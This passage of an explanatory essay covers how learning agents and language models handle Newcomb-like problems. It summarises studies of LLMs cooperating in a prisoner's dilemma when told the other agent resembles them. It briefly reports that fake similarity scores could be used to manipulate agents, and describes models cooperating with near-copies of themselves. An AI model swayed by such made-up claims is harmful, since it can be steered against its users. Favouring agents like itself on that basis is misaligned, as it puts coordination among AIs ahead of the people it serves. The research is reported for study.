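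In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows how often the program takes one box, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. If the program takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p, so the two actions earn on average

One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

Taking both boxes earns 5 more whatever p is, so the program learns to do it more often. As p falls, both averages fall too. The program's overall average is

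p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

It therefore ends up earning 5, when it could have earned 10 by always taking one box.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If such a learner keeps trying every action, comes to have accurate estimates and settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that no other action would earn more given that the agent is following that policy. Taking both boxes is ratifiable, but always taking one isn't, because an agent known to take one box would gain by occasionally taking both.

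The learning programs described earlier face Newcomb's problem every day and end up taking one box. Their predictor foresees each day's choice, including any experiments. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor can't foresee an experiment, so a program that usually takes one box will often find the opaque box full when it tries taking both. They consider this version more realistic for AI, because someone who reads a program's code may learn how likely each action is without knowing which one the program will pick.

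Some learners never settle on a policy. In a version of Death in Damascus where both cities are equally attractive, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability one half. A learner that always strongly favours the action with the higher estimated value can't do this, so its policy keeps changing. In experiments with a slightly different version, other learners did find the best policy if they reduced their exploration slowly enough.

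Bell and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could face a similar problem. Suppose a company randomly sets its cars to drive carefully or aggressively each day. Other drivers don't know which style a car is using, and the company finds that careful days have fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys. But if it makes every car careful, other drivers may learn to cut in front of them. The experiment measured the effects of careful acts, not of a policy that other drivers know about.

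A learner that assigns values to whole policies avoids this mistake, and researchers have shown that such learners tend towards the policy EDT recommends. Conitzer and Oesterheld list several methods that lead to behaviour like EDT's. One comes from *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), which describes an oil spill where a robot and a human each decide whether to make a repair. Whatever the human does, the robot is better off by 1,000 if it doesn't repair. But if their choices match more than 75% of the time, the robot does better on average by repairing.

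Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent based on Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism. With $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one, the agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. They gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it could calculate this policy without learning anything. The result therefore doesn't show that training would lead an agent to the same policy.

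Whoever gives the rewards can also influence which theory an agent appears to follow. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximise a score, which an overseer bases on the expected utility of their actions. Either the agent's decision theory or the overseer's may describe the agent's behaviour, depending on the situation. For example, an overseer who follows CDT might score both options in Newcomb's problem using the same estimate of what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes would then always get the higher score, so even an EDT agent would learn to take both.

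### Language models

Large language models learn mainly from human writing, which includes decades of argument about Newcomb's problem. In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions to test how such models reason about Newcomb-like problems. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) credits this work with first showing that more capable models tend to express attitudes more favourable to EDT. Anthropic reported the same correlation in 2026 when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7.

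Those are stated views, and a model that endorses EDT in an answer may not follow it in a game. Kundu and colleagues tested choices by having nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 3 and a lone cooperator got 0. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten responses from each model at each level.

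When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The similarity score made a large difference to most of them:

| Models | Effect of a higher similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Cooperation rose from never at 0% to always at 100%, and became constant somewhere between 60% and 80% |
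| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaked at 70% of responses when similarity was 80%, then fell to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| GPT-4o | Chose largely at random, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

The models' written reasoning helps explain the pattern. Some treated the score as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice, and usually assumed that it would otherwise defect. At a score of X%, cooperating is then worth 2 × X/100 and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better above 50%. When Kundu and colleagues added 3 points to what each player got if the other cooperated, this threshold fell to 20%, and several models began cooperating at much lower scores. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, and defected as a causalist would.

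Kundu and colleagues also had another model classify the justifications in the responses. It classified most as aiming to maximise the responding model's own points, and found that few mentioned the welfare of both players. Reasoning like Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses. So most of the cooperation doesn't seem to come from kindness. An EDT agent would cooperate in this way, but so would an FDT agent that took the score to measure shared reasoning, so the experiment can't distinguish the two theories.

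A later experiment makes it doubtful that the models follow either theory consistently. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the similarity score came from one of several sources, including moral dilemmas, personality tests, difficult academic questions, die rolls and coin tosses. The source made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified scores based on dice or coins as meaningless, and when such a score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. A match between truly random sequences would be no evidence of how the other agent would choose, so neither EDT nor FDT would recommend cooperating because of it.

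Small changes in wording mattered more. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described how different the agents were instead of how similar. Three models cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the prompt gave a source for the score, Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer defected at the highest scores, and its cooperation rose steadily with the score.

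Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests, and had the models play each other using those scores. With scores based on moral questions, the average payoff was 1.73 out of a possible 2. With scores based on agreement about difficult academic questions, it was 1.02, barely more than the payoff for mutual defection. When the models read each other's academic answers and explanations and judged their similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. Whether the same agents cooperate can therefore depend on how their similarity is measured. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could manipulate agents with made-up scores, and this kind of imitation would undermine the conditional cooperators.

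Kundu and colleagues mention two other tests from 2026. Za, Panos and Cuheln told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion, and found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason the same way, not on whether both players were the same model. Meulemans and colleagues had agents infer how similar they were from a history of interactions instead of giving them a score.

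These choices were all made in artificial games played for points, so they are only a little better than stated views as evidence of how an agent would behave with real money. Kundu and colleagues also chose their models partly to keep costs down, so their results may not hold for the most capable models.

### Reasons to expect no winner

FDT and UDT differ from their rivals mainly in problems that involve prediction or copies. If such problems are rare, competition will depend mostly on other things. Chris_Leong (2018) makes this argument in *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*. He expects imperfect predictors to be at least a few orders of magnitude more common than perfect ones, and notes that their accuracy will vary with the kind of agent they are predicting. Even someone with an agent's full source code may not know exactly what it has observed. A simple rule could also do better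 than a sophisticated theory if agents benefit from being easy to predict, for instance because others refuse to tolerate agents they can't predict.

Even a poor predictor makes the theories disagree in Newcomb's problem, but only because one prize is so much larger than the other. Suppose one decision in 10,000 involves a relevant prediction, and FDT gains $10 each time. Its advantage averages a tenth of a cent per decision. If working out what depends on what costs an extra cent of computing per decision, an agent that skips this step earns more. A builder could reduce the cost by having the agent do the full analysis only when it notices a predictor, but most of its decisions would then come from cheaper rules.

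Aryal and colleagues give an example, unrelated to Newcomb's problem, in which the better design depends on the environment. Their agents repeatedly chose between two options. In some environments, the option that usually gave a higher reward also carried a small risk of losing 1,000 points. When nearly all environments had this risk, the infra-Bayesian agent, which plans for the worst case, typically fell about 10 points short of the best possible result, while an ordinary agent that wrongly expected no such risk fell about 610 short. When nearly all environments were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent fell about 40 points short, while an ordinary agent with accurate expectations fell less than one point short.

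Trained systems may also not follow any one theory. In the discussion of Topper's study, a user called the gears to ascension points out that the theories describe ideal agents, which learning systems only approximate. The user expects a language model to handle the termite letter correctly because it has seen similar examples, but to fail on altered versions and to reason like a CDT agent in some other cases. Claude Haiku 4.5's change of behaviour when the prompt named a source for the score fits this description.

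Some people still expect trained systems to move towards something like FDT. People already have habits that resemble it, such as voting and keeping promises that nobody can enforce. A system that learned these habits might keep them when it reflected on how to decide, because they are useful. But human writing also contains the case for taking both boxes. And a system that began by judging changes to itself by their causal effects could end up as Son-of-CDT instead.

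A way of making decisions could also become common without outperforming the alternatives. Kundu and colleagues note that many agents already run on the same few models, because users want the most capable ones. If most people's agents share a model, they will often meet near-copies of themselves, which makes problems like the twin dilemma more common and cooperation between similar agents more valuable. But customers choose these models for their coding ability, price or speed, and whatever mixture of decision theories a popular model has picked up in training spreads with it.
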